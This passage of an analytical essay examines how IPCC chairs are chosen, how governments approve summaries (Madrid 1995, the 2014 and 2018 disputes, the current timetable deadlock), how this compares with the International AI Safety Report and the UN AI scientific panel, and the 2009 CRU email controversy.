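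The White House denied that the memo had influenced its decision, and ExxonMobil told BBC News that it had only passed the memo on. That answer addresses who wrote the memo, but who delivered it and what else the company did matter more. Brown (2002) reported in the Guardian article *Oil Giant Bids to Replace Climate Expert* that Randol also planned to visit the White House to discuss a new American team. PBS found that the scientists ExxonMobil had named had all retired or been replaced within two years.

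The Bush administration, however, had just rejected Kyoto and had its own reasons to dislike Watson. Dawn's *Scientist angers Bush over global warming* (2002) reported that officials said the administration was "unhappy with Watson", who had criticised Bush's climate policy. New presidents also routinely replace their predecessors' appointees. The memo proves that ExxonMobil asked for Watson's removal early and in writing, but it is much harder to establish whether the request changed the decision.

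Watson told Brown that he had always been "the advocate of good science" and had never been political. He expected to keep his post as chair because each country had one vote and he had received messages of support from rich and poor countries.

### Four days in Geneva

The plenary met in Geneva from 17 to 20 April 2002. By then, European governments and nearly all the other industrialised countries had renominated Watson themselves, and José Goldemberg of Brazil had entered the race that week. According to *Neuer IPCC-Vorsitzender gewählt*, a detailed account by Manfred Treber of the environmental group Germanwatch, the delegates had no experience of a contested election and spent most of the first three days arguing about how to hold one.

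Watson had invited Bert Bolin, his predecessor, to chair the committee that would handle nominations. Kenya objected that Bolin would give Europe a third seat when every other region had two, and a Hungarian delegate resolved this by giving up his seat. On the second afternoon the plenary debated whether the committee could consider two co-chairs for the IPCC instead of one chair. This mattered because Britain was promoting a compromise in which Watson and Pachauri would share the post.

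Accounts differ over who stopped the compromise. Dickson (2002), writing for the news site SciDev.Net, blamed the United States for rejecting it. John Houghton, a British scientist who had recently stepped down as a working group co-chair, said it was "understandably not attractive to India, other developing countries, or to Pachauri himself", according to Physics Today's *Watson Dumped from Climate Panel* (2002). Both accounts may be true. Pachauri's supporters had little reason to share a post they expected him to win outright, and by the second evening delegates were telling one another that most of Africa was behind him.

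On Friday morning Watson proposed moving to a vote and gave up the chair for that item to a Russian vice-chair, Yuri Izrael. Portugal, Germany and Britain asked for a pause to consult, which Saudi Arabia opposed. Sudan's delegate said the vote had already begun, in which case nobody could interrupt it or leave the room. Argentina's delegate demanded that Izrael answer the request for a pause or face removal, and the Saudi delegate responded with a motion of his own, which he later withdrew. The meeting broke for lunch at one o'clock.

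The official record, the IPCC's *Draft Report of the Nineteenth Session* (2003), lists 76 votes for Pachauri, 49 for Watson and 7 for Goldemberg, with one invalid. Some early reports had the count wrong, including *International climate chief voted out* (2002), which put it at 57 to 49. Watson congratulated Pachauri and offered to help him.

### Why Watson lost

The Guardian, citing diplomats, described a behind-the-scenes American campaign to turn developing countries against Watson; All Our Yesterdays' *April 19, 2002* (2022) reproduces the passage. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, also reported that lobbyists for ExxonMobil and Southern Company, a large American electric utility, had worked in Geneva with members of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Its press release, *ExxonMobil, Bush Administration Succeed in Ousting Top Global Warming Scientist* (2002),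 was written on the day of the vote.

Pachauri's margin was wide enough that such lobbying may not have decided the election. Even if all seven of Goldemberg's supporters had switched to Watson in a second ballot, Watson would still have needed 11 of Pachauri's 76 votes to win. The United States may have changed that many votes, but the ballot was secret, so no one can check.

Developing countries had their own reasons, because every previous chair had come from Europe or the United States and they had been asking for a larger part in the panel since its first years. Harlan Watson, who led the American delegation and was no relation to the chair, used this argument. CBS News' *U.S. Scientist Booted Off Climate Panel* quotes him as saying, "We weren't against Dr. Watson. We were for Dr. Pachauri". But delegates told Physics Today they thought Washington wanted better relations with India,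 credit for supporting a developing country and, above all, a chair who was not American, because the IPCC would then carry less weight in American politics.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, argued in its commentary *IPCC's ex-"Political" Scientist* that Watson had "orchestrated his own demise" and pointed out that 75 other governments had voted the same way as the United States. The number is right, but it doesn't show why they voted that way. Delegates could have wanted an Indian chair or a quieter one.

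Oil exporters had another reason to oppose Watson. Treber credits him with answering Saudi Arabia's objections to the Summary for Policymakers by proposing alternative wording almost every time, which kept the text from becoming much weaker. A chair who does this well antagonizes governments that vote on whether he stays. Most governments still trusted Watson to interpret the science, but he lost because the election also decided which part of the world should lead the panel.

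After the confusion in Geneva, delegates asked for clear written rules before the next election, and the panel adopted them in 2006. The limit on the chair's terms came later, as part of the reforms that IPCC (2012) refers to. The present rules also discourage governments from nominating a foreigner without the consent of that person's own government, which gives the home government something close to a veto. If this rule had existed in 2002, Watson's European supporters would have found it much harder to keep him in the race after the United States dropped him, unless Britain had nominated him as one of its own citizens.

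### Pachauri, Lee and Skea

Pachauri was not the quieter chair Washington may have hoped for when it backed him. Within weeks of the vote he told Physics Today that the world needed "to go far beyond the reduction of emissions laid down in the Kyoto Protocol", the treaty Bush had rejected as too demanding. There had been signs of his views, since he had given scientific advice for *Earth in the Balance*, the 1992 book by Al Gore, Bush's opponent in the 2000 election. He became more outspoken as his term went on. Solomon also got her post, and in 2007 her working group called the warming of the climate "unequivocal". A government can help to choose the IPCC's leaders, but those leaders have limited control over the findings, which hundreds of authors and reviewers write and check.

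Governments re-elected Pachauri by acclamation in September 2008 (IISD, 2008), the year after the panel shared the Nobel Peace Prize. He denied accusations about his finances in 2010 and stayed in office. In February 2015 a woman who worked at his institute in New Delhi made a complaint of sexual harassment against him, and the police opened an investigation. He denied this too, but resigned from the IPCC on 24 February, the day a plenary opened in Nairobi.

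The panel followed its rule for vacancies. Ismail El Gizouli of Sudan, one of the vice-chairs, served as acting chair until October, when governments met in Dubrovnik and elected Hoesung Lee of South Korea over Jean-Pascal van Ypersele of Belgium by 78 votes to 56. The timing helped, because Pachauri's term was due to end that autumn anyway and the fifth assessment had already come out in 2014. Because Pachauri resigned, governments never had to decide whether an accusation about a chair's personal conduct was a reason to remove him, or who would investigate it.

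Lee served one term. In July 2023, governments meeting in Nairobi elected Jim Skea from a field of four. He beat Thelma Krug of Brazil by 90 votes to 69 in a second ballot. Contested elections are now normal, but Watson is still the only sitting chair to have lost one.

### How the AI chairs got their posts

Britain "commissioned" Bengio to chair the project, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a notice on how the project works. This first appointment involved no election, and the project's advisory panel of government nominees did not choose him.

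The UN panel's selection had more steps. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, required the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 people, with no more than two from any one country or employer. Governments could suggest names, but the resolution guaranteed these only "due consideration". Applications came from more than 140 countries between 25 September and 31 October 2025. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies reviewed them.

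Governments had disagreed about how much control to give themselves. Tony Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries and later joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. He writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to have more say over nominations and a channel for guiding the panel's administration. He says richer countries "fervently opposed" any such channel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had proposed a compromise in which a council of 40 member states would sit alongside the expert committee to provide political legitimacy. The final resolution includes no council.

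The General Assembly voted on the Secretary-General's list on 12 February 2026, after the United States asked for a recorded vote. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not vote.

The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the United States also would not hand authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that it considered the selection "non-transparent". These objections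 concern the panel's existence and selection method, and the delegate did not call any member unsuitable. Two of the 40 members are American professors.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one proposed member, Andrei Neznamov, a Russian specialist in AI regulation who holds a senior post at the state-owned bank Sberbank. Ukraine's delegate saw a possible conflict of interest. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could register its doubts about him only by withholding support from all 40 members.

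At its first meeting, on 3 March, the panel elected Bengio, from Canada, and Ressa, from the Philippines, as co-chairs. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. This arrangement resembles the shared chair that Britain proposed in 2002. Rich and poor countries do not have to compete for a single post on the UN panel, so one of the motives for opposing Watson does not apply there.

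### Who could remove an AI chair

The British government can probably remove the chair of the International AI Safety Report, either by appointing someone else for the next edition or by no longer commissioning the report. Other governments could complain or withdraw their nominees from the advisory panel. Bengio's position as chair depends on one government's continued support, much as Watson's nomination did, but no other group of countries could renominate Bengio if he lost that support.

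At the UN, the members' three-year terms run until 11 February 2029, and the resolution contains no procedure for removing a member or a co-chair before then. The Secretary-General recommended the list of members but received no power to withdraw a name. Removal would most likely come from the 40 members, since a body that elects its officers can normally replace them, but that would depend on the panel's rules of procedure, which the resolution does not set out. Oweke notes that the IPCC's plenary decides such rules for its scientists, whereas at the UN panel the co-chairs and vice-chairs do so. The co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, would therefore help write the rules for their own removal. On the day of the vote, Britain's delegate urged the members to agree on their procedures and publish them.

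The resolution obliges members of the UN's scientific panel on AI to keep disclosing their interests, but it names nobody to judge the disclosures or decide what should follow, so a serious complaint would quickly raise the question of who should handle it. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls for a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must step aside. Such a committee would handle cases like the panel's ties to people who had funded AI companies, which *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in September 2026. A draft rule for the European Union's own scientific panel on AI, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, provides for the European Commission to replace a dismissed expert.

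The General Assembly could take the more drastic step of ending the panel. It will review the Global Digital Compact at its 82nd session, in 2027, and may then decide whether the panel's terms of reference should continue. It could also pass a new resolution at any time. Either course would need far more votes than the United States gathered in February, and ending the panel to remove one or two members would remove all 40.

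This arrangement protects Bengio and Ressa better than Watson was protected. A powerful government cannot put up a rival and collect votes, as happened in Geneva, and the American objection of 2026 did not remove anyone. But it also gives them a weaker claim on governments. The list of experts was approved by 117 countries three weeks before those experts chose their leaders, so no government voted for either of them as co-chair. When governments elect an IPCC chair, even the losing side has taken part in the choice, which makes it harder for them to disown the winner.

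A chair can also have a mandate without winning a contested election. Bolin never faced one, yet he had perhaps more standing with delegations than any of his successors. His mandate came from the consent of the panel's governments, which kept control of its rules and reports. The AI co-chairs have to earn that consent after taking office, mainly through the briefings they may give the General Assembly up to twice a year.

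At the first of these, on 19 June 2026, Ressa told delegates that the members were committed to one another and to humanity, and "not even to the countries we're from", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). When the floor opened, Uruguay's delegate praised the panel's impartiality, speaking only for Uruguay, and then read a statement for the developing countries' bloc. The bloc had wanted governments to have more influence over the panel, and the 2027 review will be its first formal chance to ask again.

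## Government approval of the text: what it gives scientists and what it costs them

Governments approve each sentence of a Summary for Policymakers by consensus. They can't settle a disagreement about a sentence by voting, as they do when they can't agree on an IPCC chair. The report's authors are in the room during the approval and can refuse wording that the chapters do not support.

IPCC (2024) defines three kinds of endorsement. Governments "approve" a summary line by line and "adopt" a synthesis report section by section. They only "accept" the full chapters, meaning that they consider them comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not discussed the wording. Delegates therefore argue over about 30 pages, while the thousand or more pages behind each working group's summary stay much as the authors wrote them.

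### An approval session

Governments have several chances to influence a report before the session opens. They approve its outline, and De Pryck notes in *Governmental Approval* that oil producers have sometimes objected to the term "fossil fuel" at that stage. Governments later comment on drafts, including a draft of the summary. The authors use these comments to predict which statements will cause trouble. They may drop such a statement before the session, which De Pryck calls self-censorship, or keep it and prepare to defend it.

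The working group's co-chairs choose when to release the final draft, often only a day or even an hour before the session. According to *The Politics of Approval*, a book chapter based on interviews and observation, delegations that receive the text early have time to prepare objections, while those that receive it very late begin the meeting by complaining.

An approval session lasts about a week. A screen at the front shows the text, with the current passage highlighted in yellow. The co-chair and the scientists who wrote the passage sit on a podium facing the delegations. A delegate who wants a change has to argue for it from the underlying report or from the IPCC's rules, for example by objecting that a phrase is unclear, gives only one side of the evidence or tells governments what to do. The scientists say whether the new wording fits their chapter, and often offer another version.

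If a few delegations remain dissatisfied, the chair can send them with the authors to a "huddle", an informal talk at the back of the hall or in a corridor. A dispute among many delegations goes to a contact group led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country, which may meet for days. Any agreed wording goes back to the plenary, where the sentence passes if nobody asks to speak against it. If no wording satisfies everyone, governments can record the dissent in a footnote or the minutes, or agree to delete the sentence.

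Authors can stop governments from rewriting a statement much more easily than they can stop them from deleting it. De Pryck finds that governments generally can't alter a statement without the authors' consent unless they are willing to expose the IPCC to severe criticism. But authors have no comparable protection when every delegation would rather drop the subject. The philosopher John Broome, who worked on the 2014 synthesis report, recalled that governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, which they could hardly do at every session. The delegates became "suddenly more cooperative", and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

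Experienced chairs go slowly at first, to earn the delegates' trust, and rely on time pressure later. The second day often ends with the plenary still on the opening paragraphs, and the last session usually runs through the night. This is hard on small delegations. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one of the synthesis report approvals counted in *The Politics of Approval*, 104 were typically represented by one person, who can't sit in the plenary and a contact group at the same time. During the approval of the sixth assessment's three working group reports, the EU and its members made 24% of the recorded interventions, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%. Japan has brought the largest delegations on average but spoke far less than India, which usually sends about three people.

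### The bargain

Scientists put up with all this because approval gives a report more authority afterwards. In 2009 Pachauri told a UN climate summit that governments had approved the IPCC's 2007 report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". A delegation that wants to deny a finding at a COP has to explain why its own government approved it. De Pryck considers approval one of the main reasons policymakers regard the IPCC as legitimate, and adds that campaign groups have begun to use the approved summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits.

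In return, governments can make a statement vaguer or keep out something that might hurt them in the treaty talks. When Working Group III brought its summary for approval in 2014, governments were already negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. The draft included a graph of emissions by country income group. How a report groups countries affects which of them seem responsible for cutting emissions. In written comments, rich countries had asked for more about present and future emissions, while developing countries wanted more about past ones. Governments also fought over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Some authors complained that they had ended up with a summary by policymakers instead of a summary for policymakers. In 2023, the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened the message of the latest synthesis report through similar bargaining, according to EcoWatch's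 *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

John Houghton, the former co-chair of Working Group I, wrote in 2007 that nobody had changed a summary for political or ideological reasons. The same claim is hard to believe about the 2014 summary, at least. But most government comments are less dramatic, and De Pryck thinks they usually make the text clearer and sometimes bring an abstract statement closer to reality. The summaries also tend to grow during government review and approval, by 17 to 53% in recent assessments, which is evidence against the idea that governments mainly cut. But much of what they add may be caveats, so the growth doesn't prove that the message survives intact.

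### Madrid, 1995

In November 1995 about 100 governments met in Madrid to approve Working Group I's summary for the second assessment. The most disputed sentence, in its approved form, said that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". Saudi Arabia, supported by Kuwait, contested it. Governments chose "discernible" during the session, after some delegates objected to stronger wording. The American climate researcher Benjamin Santer was the convening lead author of the chapter behind the sentence.

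Mohammad Al-Sabban, an official of the Saudi petroleum ministry, led the opposition. *Oil kingdom and a ‘high priest’ stall action for 30 years* (Chemnick, 2018) gives Santer's account of their quarrel. Al-Sabban told Santer that his job was to serve the world's governments and not to have an independent opinion. Santer answered, in front of the delegates, that his job was to get the science right. He then set up an after-hours meeting to go through the objections, and it lasted all night. The Saudis did not come, and the next day Al-Sabban raised the same objections.

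By then, other delegations that had shared some of his doubts had changed their minds. The Saudis gave in when they faced a footnote showing that they alone opposed the finding. Delegations dislike being named in a summary, so threatening a footnote can help the authors more than publishing one.

This is Santer's version, and he took part in the argument. *The Politics of Approval* draws on accounts by Houghton, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider and the campaigner Jeremy Leggett, which also describe repeated objections from the Saudi delegation and notes passing between it and Don Pearlman, an American lawyer who lobbied for fossil fuel interests. None of these witnesses sympathised with the Saudis, but the outcome is not in dispute. A government opposed to the sentence could delay it for days but could not remove it while the authors held firm and the other delegations had accepted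 their reasons.

The following year, critics outside the IPCC attacked Santer himself. After Madrid he had revised his chapter to answer comments from reviewers and governments and to match the approved summary, as the IPCC's procedures required. The Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group, accused him of removing passages that expressed doubt. In June 1996 Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, repeated the charge in the *Wall Street Journal* and called the affair a corruption of peer review. Santer and 40 other scientists replied in the same newspaper that he had followed the rules, and the IPCC's leaders defended him.

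The order of work had left Santer open to this. Scientists wrote a chapter, governments met, and then the chapter changed. Each step had a reason, but a newspaper reader could easily mistake the last one for political tampering. Under the IPCC's current rules, authors may change an accepted chapter only to make it consistent with the summary, apart from minor editing, and the changes must be identified in writing. A written list of changes would have answered part of Seitz's charge, but perhaps not removed the suspicion behind it.

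The charge did much less damage among delegations. In July 1996 most ministers at the COP in Geneva backed a declaration endorsing the assessment, over the objections of Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters. Governments had watched the argument in Madrid and knew how the sentence had come about. Their delegates had already questioned the finding as hard as they could, although Santer's public reputation still needed defending in the newspapers.

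### A refusal to "welcome" a report

Approval does less to bind governments once a report is finished. The governments that adopted the Paris Agreement had invited the IPCC to report on warming of 1.5°C, and the panel approved the summary in South Korea in October 2018. The Saudis were again among the last to drop their objections, according to Chemnick. The United States approved the text but asked for a statement in the minutes that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings.

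Two months later, at the COP in Katowice, Poland, most delegations wanted the conference to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia refused. De Pryck attributes this to concern that other countries would use the report to call for more stringent action. Because a COP decision also requires consensus, the four governments had a second chance to object without reopening any text they had approved in October, this time with no authors on the podium to answer them. In the end, the conference welcomed the report's "timely completion".

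Pachauri's claim about ownership therefore needs qualifying, because governments found it awkward to deny what they had approved but quite easy to avoid saying that it mattered. Their refusal did not, however, keep the report out of the negotiations. Few scientists had studied the 1.5°C goal before Paris, and *The Politics of Approval* presents the report as the clearest case of an IPCC assessment turning a number that diplomats had agreed on into a serious subject for research and negotiation.

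### The deadlock over the next reports

Authors have still less protection when governments argue about dates. In January 2024 governments agreed that the synthesis report of the seventh assessment should appear in 2029. They could not agree on dates for the three working group reports that come before it, either then or at the next five sessions (Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and Addis Ababa). Bomzan lists the four timetables that remained when Skea suspended the Addis Ababa session in October 2026.

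| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The dispute is over whether the reports on impacts and on cutting emissions will be ready for the global stocktake that ends at the COP in late 2028. The physical science report would appear by May 2028 under all four schedules, and nobody is trying to delay it.

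*IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) reports that many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028. They argue that the stocktake is when governments will use the findings. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state told Carbon Brief that the delay was a "travesty", because people at home needed the science to save lives. According to *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal on major review* (Varadhan, 2026), governments might have to plan the next phase of climate action without, for example, an agreed assessment of how far some warming can be reversed.

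Saudi Arabia, India, China, Russia and Kenya have resisted a timetable built around the stocktake. India says it worries about the participation of scientists from developing countries, and that the IPCC exists to inform the world about warming, not to serve one process under one treaty. Saudi Arabia objects to overlapping reviews and closely spaced approval sessions, which small government teams would struggle to follow. It also objects to a work plan driven by what it calls the political priorities of a select group. Russia wants enough time for authors and reviewers, and dismisses the risk that authors would leave or the literature would become outdated during a longer cycle. Kenya also stresses the inclusion of developing countries.

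This complaint is partly fair. The IPCC selected its authors only in August 2025, and a country that sends one delegate can't properly review three reports in four months. The stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, and even under the two fastest remaining timetables, only the physical science report would be finished by then. The other two reports would arrive in time for the political decisions at the COP but too late for the technical work that informs those decisions. Antigua and Barbuda had proposed finishing all three by April 2028, but that option was dropped.

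The capacity argument would be stronger if the countries with the least capacity made it, but many of them want the faster schedule. Long meetings also hurt them. Skea said after Addis Ababa that many of the smaller and more vulnerable countries had had to leave when the session overran, according to AFP's *UN climate panel head wants swift end to deadlock* (2026). Saudi Arabia has long used delay for its own sake in climate talks, so its concern for reviewers is hard to take at face value. India and Kenya deserve more benefit of the doubt, because developing countries have complained about their place in the IPCC from the start.

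In Madrid, Santer could point to the evidence and ask Al-Sabban for his. The evidence in an IPCC report cannot settle whether a deadline is fair, so scientists could not refuse a timetable as they might refuse a sentence in the text. After Addis Ababa, 117 scientists working on the assessment signed an open letter promising to continue and arguing that a report has no purpose if it arrives after the decision it should inform.

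The governments had also failed in October to agree on a budget for the rest of the assessment, which left the panel short of spending authority as well as money. When they resumed online in December, they approved $11.7 million for 2027, according to La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*. They will return to the timetable in Singapore in March 2027. Carbon Brief reported that Vautard conceded the work could continue, but only "under very difficult conditions".

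### How far the United States has withdrawn

The United States missed part of this argument. It had attended every plenary from 1988 until February 2025, when the administration denied its officials permission to travel to Hangzhou. It also missed the Lima session that October. NASA ended its contract for the unit supporting Working Group III and abolished the post of chief scientist, held by Kate Calvin, one of that group's co-chairs. The government also stopped nominating authors and contributing money. It had given about $67 million over the panel's history, more than four times as much as the next-largest direct contributor, the EU, according to Carbon Brief.

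President Trump made this absence policy in a memorandum of 7 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). It orders agencies to withdraw from the IPCC as soon as possible, and lists the panel among bodies outside the UN, even though two UN agencies founded it. This listing may be a mistake, but it has little effect, because any member of the UN or of WMO may take part in the IPCC and the memorandum takes the United States out of neither. A later president could return to the IPCC by sending a delegation to the next plenary, whereas returning to the UNFCCC might require a Senate vote.

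The US government's withdrawal is therefore nearly complete, though reversible, but American scientists have withdrawn much less. Universities and philanthropies have raised money to send authors whom the government no longer supports, and in October 2026 the IPCC's interim secretary, Ko Barrett, was an American. The loss of US funding also has a precedent. The first Trump administration cut its contributions in 2017, other countries gave more, and the United States later resumed paying.

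If the United States stays away from the approval sessions, it can't soften the next summaries, which may suit the authors. But it won't have approved them either, so an American government that wants to reject the seventh assessment will be able to say that it never agreed to the text. In 2018, when its delegates took part, they had to ask for a reservation in the minutes.

### The AI reports and the missing plenary

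Every government is in that position with the International AI Safety Report. For the 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the chair and the independent writers jointly had "full discretion" over the content. Government nominees could comment but not decide, as with the interim report of 2024. A disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

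Backing the report is therefore a much weaker commitment than approving an IPCC summary. The 2026 edition lists 29 countries that nominated advisers, together with the EU, the OECD and the UN. The countries include China, India, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. British and Indian ministers contributed forewords. The United States, which had agreed at Bletchley to support the project, is absent. In the month the edition was published, it voted against the membership of the UN AI panel.

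The writers gained speed and plain wording from this arrangement. They could report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In an IPCC plenary, a contact group might have spent several nights on such a comparison between groups of countries. But Bengio can't remind governments that they own the text, as Pachauri did in 2009. A delegation that dislikes a finding, such as one about the loss of control of AI systems, can treat it as the opinion of distinguished experts.

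All UN member states backed the creation of the UN AI panel, but it has no plenary of governments to question its draft. Oweke argued in June 2026 that the findings of such a body lose scientific credibility if governments are too closely involved, but that policymakers may find them irrelevant if scientists work in complete isolation. Oweke thinks the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart strike this balance by giving governments and experts separate places to work and rules for when they meet. Governments help choose the questions and approve the summaries, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports.

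Developing and richer countries disagreed on where that balance lay. The developing countries' bloc wanted a channel for government guidance, which richer countries opposed. Both sides agreed that the panel should be protected from large technology companies and that the UN should provide only administrative support. They could not settle the rest, so they adopted what Oweke calls a vague resolution "out of political expediency".

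The division was as much about who would benefit from independence as about independence itself. Rich countries have more of the world's leading AI researchers, so an expert body independent of governments would probably still hear from people they know and trust. Developing countries have fewer such researchers but a large majority of votes in the UN, so a government channel is more valuable to them.

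Oweke's idea of a balance is sensible but doesn't tell a designer where to put the limits, since any failure can be explained afterwards as too much government or too little. The IPCC's history is a more specific guide. In Madrid, the central finding survived close questioning by governments and gained weight from it. Governments have done the worst damage in the current cycle through their control over the calendar and the budget. The UN AI panel avoids part of that problem because the General Assembly's founding resolution requires a yearly report, so no delegation can hold up the date in a plenary.

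The Oxford proposal for a council of 40 states, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), would have brought some of the questioning back. The council could add footnotes with dissenting opinions to the annual report, and could change its language if two-thirds of members supported an amendment. It would aim for consensus on the final text but could approve it by a two-thirds vote. A single objector could therefore add a footnote but not block the report, which is roughly the position Saudi Arabia was in at the end of the Madrid session. The risk with amendments is that 27 governments could rewrite a finding that the evidence supported, unless the experts also had the IPCC authors' right to refuse.

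## The 2009 emails and the Copenhagen negotiations

Scientists who defend IPCC summaries before governments have usually spent years emailing one another about the evidence, never expecting delegates to read what they wrote. In November 2009, three weeks before the COP in Copenhagen, someone published about a thousand such emails online. Saudi Arabia's chief negotiator used them against the IPCC on the conference's opening day.

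### The file from East Anglia

The emails came from the Climatic Research Unit (CRU), a group of about 16 people at the University of East Anglia in England. CRU compiles one of the main records of land temperature since 1850 and uses tree rings to estimate temperatures before that. Several of its members had helped write IPCC reports. An unknown person copied files from CRU's backup server, and on 17 November an anonymous commenter on a sceptical blog, The Air Vent, announced their release, writing that climate science was "too important to be kept under wraps".

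The comment described the selection as random, but Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010) presumed in *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review* that somebody had picked the emails to support a point of view. They counted 1,073 emails, written between March 1996 and 12 November 2009. The set of files containing them made up less than 0.3% of what the server held. Phil Jones, CRU's director, wrote 174 of the emails, Michael Mann of Pennsylvania State University wrote 140, and CRU's tree-ring specialist Keith Briffa wrote 117. Benjamin Santer, who had faced the Saudi delegation in Madrid, wrote 51.

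Most of the file was routine talk about data and conferences. The damage came from a few messages, nearly all by Jones, about a graph, two papers he disliked and requests for data.

### "Hide the decline"

In 1999 Jones was preparing a graph of northern hemisphere temperatures over the past thousand years for the cover of a short annual WMO report. Thermometer records go back only to about 1850, so for earlier centuries researchers rely on *proxies*, natural records such as tree rings, corals and ice cores. One line on the graph used Briffa's measurements of wood density in tree rings. These had matched thermometer readings well from the late nineteenth century until about 1960. After that, measured temperatures rose and the tree-ring line did not keep up, a mismatch that researchers call *divergence* and do not fully understand.

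On 16 November Jones told colleagues that he had just completed "Mike's Nature trick" of adding real temperatures to each line, from 1981 onwards for most and from 1961 for Briffa's, "to hide the decline". Mike was Mann, who had published a much-discussed reconstruction of past temperatures in *Nature* the year before.

Many people took this as a confession that scientists had concealed global cooling. But the decline was in the tree-ring line, while thermometers showed warming. CRU's scientists had also described the divergence openly, including in *Nature* in 1998. Even Lord Lawson, who chaired the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group sceptical of climate policy, accepted that "trick" meant a good way of doing something. He said so in evidence printed in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The disclosure of climate data from the Climatic Research Unit*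 (2010).

Lawson objected to the hiding. He argued that when a proxy departs from measured temperatures, a normal person concludes that the proxy may not be very reliable. He had a point, because there are no thermometer readings from the Middle Ages to check the tree rings against. Someone looking at the WMO cover could not have known to raise this doubt, since neither the graph nor its caption explained that one tree-ring line stopped in 1960 and continued with thermometer readings. Russell and colleagues called the graph misleading for this reason. They did not object to scientists cutting a series short or joining two kinds of data, as long as they told the reader.

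The Commons committee had been kinder, describing "hide the decline" as shorthand for discarding data known to be erroneous. That description is too generous, because nobody is sure why the tree-ring data diverged from measured temperatures. The graph was minor, but a similar figure had appeared in the IPCC's 2001 report. The 2007 report discussed the divergence in its text, and Russell's team found nothing misleading in its treatment of the tree-ring evidence.

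### "Keep them out"

Jones and the American scientist Kevin Trenberth led the chapter on observed temperatures in the IPCC's 2007 report. In July 2004 Jones told Mann that he could not see two recent papers getting into the report. He wrote that he and Trenberth would keep them out somehow, "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature ...".

One of the papers, by Ross McKitrick and Patrick Michaels, argued that economic development around weather stations had caused much of the warming they recorded. It estimated that correcting for this would lower the late twentieth-century trend over land from 0.27°C per decade to 0.11°C or even 0.06°C, which would make more than half of the measured warming on land an artefact.

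The chapter's first two drafts did not cite the paper, and the chapter authors rejected a reviewer's complaint about the omission. The published chapter cites it and gives reasons for rejecting its argument. Jones told Russell's team that he had written the email on the spur of the moment, that another author led the section, and that the whole group had decided what went in. Brian Hoskins, one of the chapter's review editors, confirmed that the group decided together and that Jones was one of many people involved. Russell's team rejected the charge that Jones had abused his position. They accepted that the chapter authors might have dismissed the paper too easily, but they had no evidence of this.

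The IPCC's procedures probably did more to clear Jones than his own explanation did. He had written in an email that he intended to exclude a paper, which was hard to explain away. But the IPCC publishes reviewers' comments and authors' replies, so investigators could compare his threat with what the chapter's authors did.

The investigators reached a similar verdict on the reaction to a paper in the journal *Climate Research*. The paper, published in 2003, claimed that recent warmth was not unusual, and Jones and others considered it badly flawed. Jones told Mann he would have nothing more to do with the journal until it got rid of the editor responsible. The publisher later admitted that the journal should have asked for revisions, and several editors resigned. Russell's team thought the reaction was strong but understandable, and did not count it as undue pressure.

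### Requests for data

The criticism that CRU had not been open enough was justified. When an Australian critic, Warwick Hughes, asked Jones for CRU's raw temperature data, Jones asked why he should hand over 25 years of work when "your aim is to try and find something wrong with it". Scientists test results by trying to find something wrong with them, so this was a bad reason to withhold the data. CRU also had a better reason to withhold some of it, because several national weather services had supplied their data on condition that CRU did not pass it on.

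Britain's Freedom of Information Act took effect in January 2005. A month later Jones wrote that if two of his critics heard of the Act, he would "delete the file rather than send to anyone". In 2007 someone asked for a list of the weather stations behind CRU's temperature record. The university pointed to two large public databases without saying which of their stations CRU had used. After an appeal it promised the list, and sent it about six months later.

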